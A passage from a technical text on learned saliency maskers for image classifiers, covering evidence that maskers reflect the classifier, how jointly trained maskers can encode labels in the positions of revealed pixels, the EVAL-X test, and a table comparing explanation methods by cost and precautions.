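Searching for a mask involves running the classifier on the image being explained. A trained masker produces a mask without running the classifier, and it may have learned where objects usually are or how to recognise them independently of the classifier. Stalder and colleagues suggest that when the masker and the classifier indicate different classes, the masker might have learned to detect the object better. That would help with finding objects, but a mask over an object that the classifier missed does not explain the classifier's output.

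Some evidence suggests that maskers reflect the classifier. Stalder and colleagues' masker marked a region for "bottle" in a photograph without a bottle, and the classifier had given that class a probability above 60%. The masker also included the tracks in its masks for trains, as did the other methods. Dabkowski and Gal found that the masker for AlexNet, a weaker classifier, selected larger regions than the maskers for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, although all three maskers used the same pretrained encoder.

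Phang and colleagues showed that their masks changed when they randomised the classifier's weights. This is weaker evidence because their masker takes the classifier's activations as input, so randomising the weights would change the masks in any case.

Another objection is that a masker can encode the answer in the mask. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed this with L2X, which trains a masker and a new classifier together. When the masker could reveal only one pixel of each handwritten digit, the classifier still classified 96% of the digits correctly.

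One pixel cannot show the shape of a digit, so the masker must recognise the digit itself and encode it in the pixel's position, for example by revealing one position for every 3 and another for every 7. The classifier learns to predict the digit from that position. Jethani and colleagues proved that the optimal solution reveals at most one pixel if the image fully determines the label, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and every extra pixel incurs a penalty.

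The proof covers only classifiers trained together with the masker. A frozen classifier cannot learn a new code, so the methods of Dabkowski and Gal and of Stalder and colleagues avoid this failure. However, Jethani and colleagues object that a frozen classifier must classify masked images unlike those it was trained on.

A masker could also learn to produce shapes that a frozen classifier already recognises. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. A masker that recognises a balloon could then cut out an oval whatever the pixels inside it show. On COCO, Stalder and colleagues' masker for ResNet-50 sometimes marked an area at the top of photographs containing people. They suspected poorly chosen training settings, but a masker that had learned to produce such shapes would give similar results.

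Phang and colleagues' retrained classifiers are at greater risk of picking up clues from a mask's shape, because they learn from masked images. Training against a pool of 30 earlier versions probably makes a shared code harder to establish, but doesn't rule one out.

Jethani and colleagues proposed a test called EVAL-X. It trains a separate classifier on images in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden, regardless of the content. These random masks carry no information about the class, so the classifier cannot learn a code from them. If it cannot identify the digit from the single pixel that a masker reveals, the masker must have encoded the answer. Their own masker, REAL-X, trains against such a classifier from the start.

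Randomly hiding pixels in a 784-pixel image almost always leaves between 350 and 434 of them visible, so the test classifier is rarely if ever trained on images as sparse as those it later has to classify. It would handle them correctly if it had learned the ideal solution, but real training may not achieve that. The test also shows whether the revealed pixels contain information about the class, which is not quite the same as whether the original classifier uses them.

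Checking a single image takes less computation. One can run the original classifier on two edited copies, one that keeps only the region the masker proposes and one that deletes it, with the removed pixels replaced by a fill that was not used to train the masker. This takes two forward passes and tests whether the region affects the classifier's output, though the edited images may still be unlike those the classifier was trained on.

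### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the question, the number of images and the available access to the network:

| Purpose | Suitable method | Cost per map | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check of many images | Grad-CAM, or a blurred map of gradient × image; a learned masker for very large collections | One forward pass and at most one backward pass, after any training | Delete the highlighted region in a sample of images |
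| Testable claim about one image | Optimised mask, using both games | 300 to 9,600 steps per game | Repeat from other starting masks and test with another fill |
| Fine structure | Raw gradient, followed by a full-resolution mask such as FGVis | One forward and one backward pass, then a full search | Check that the detail is not a pattern from pooling or striding |
| No access to derivatives | RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 forward passes, shared by all classes | Repeat with new random masks |
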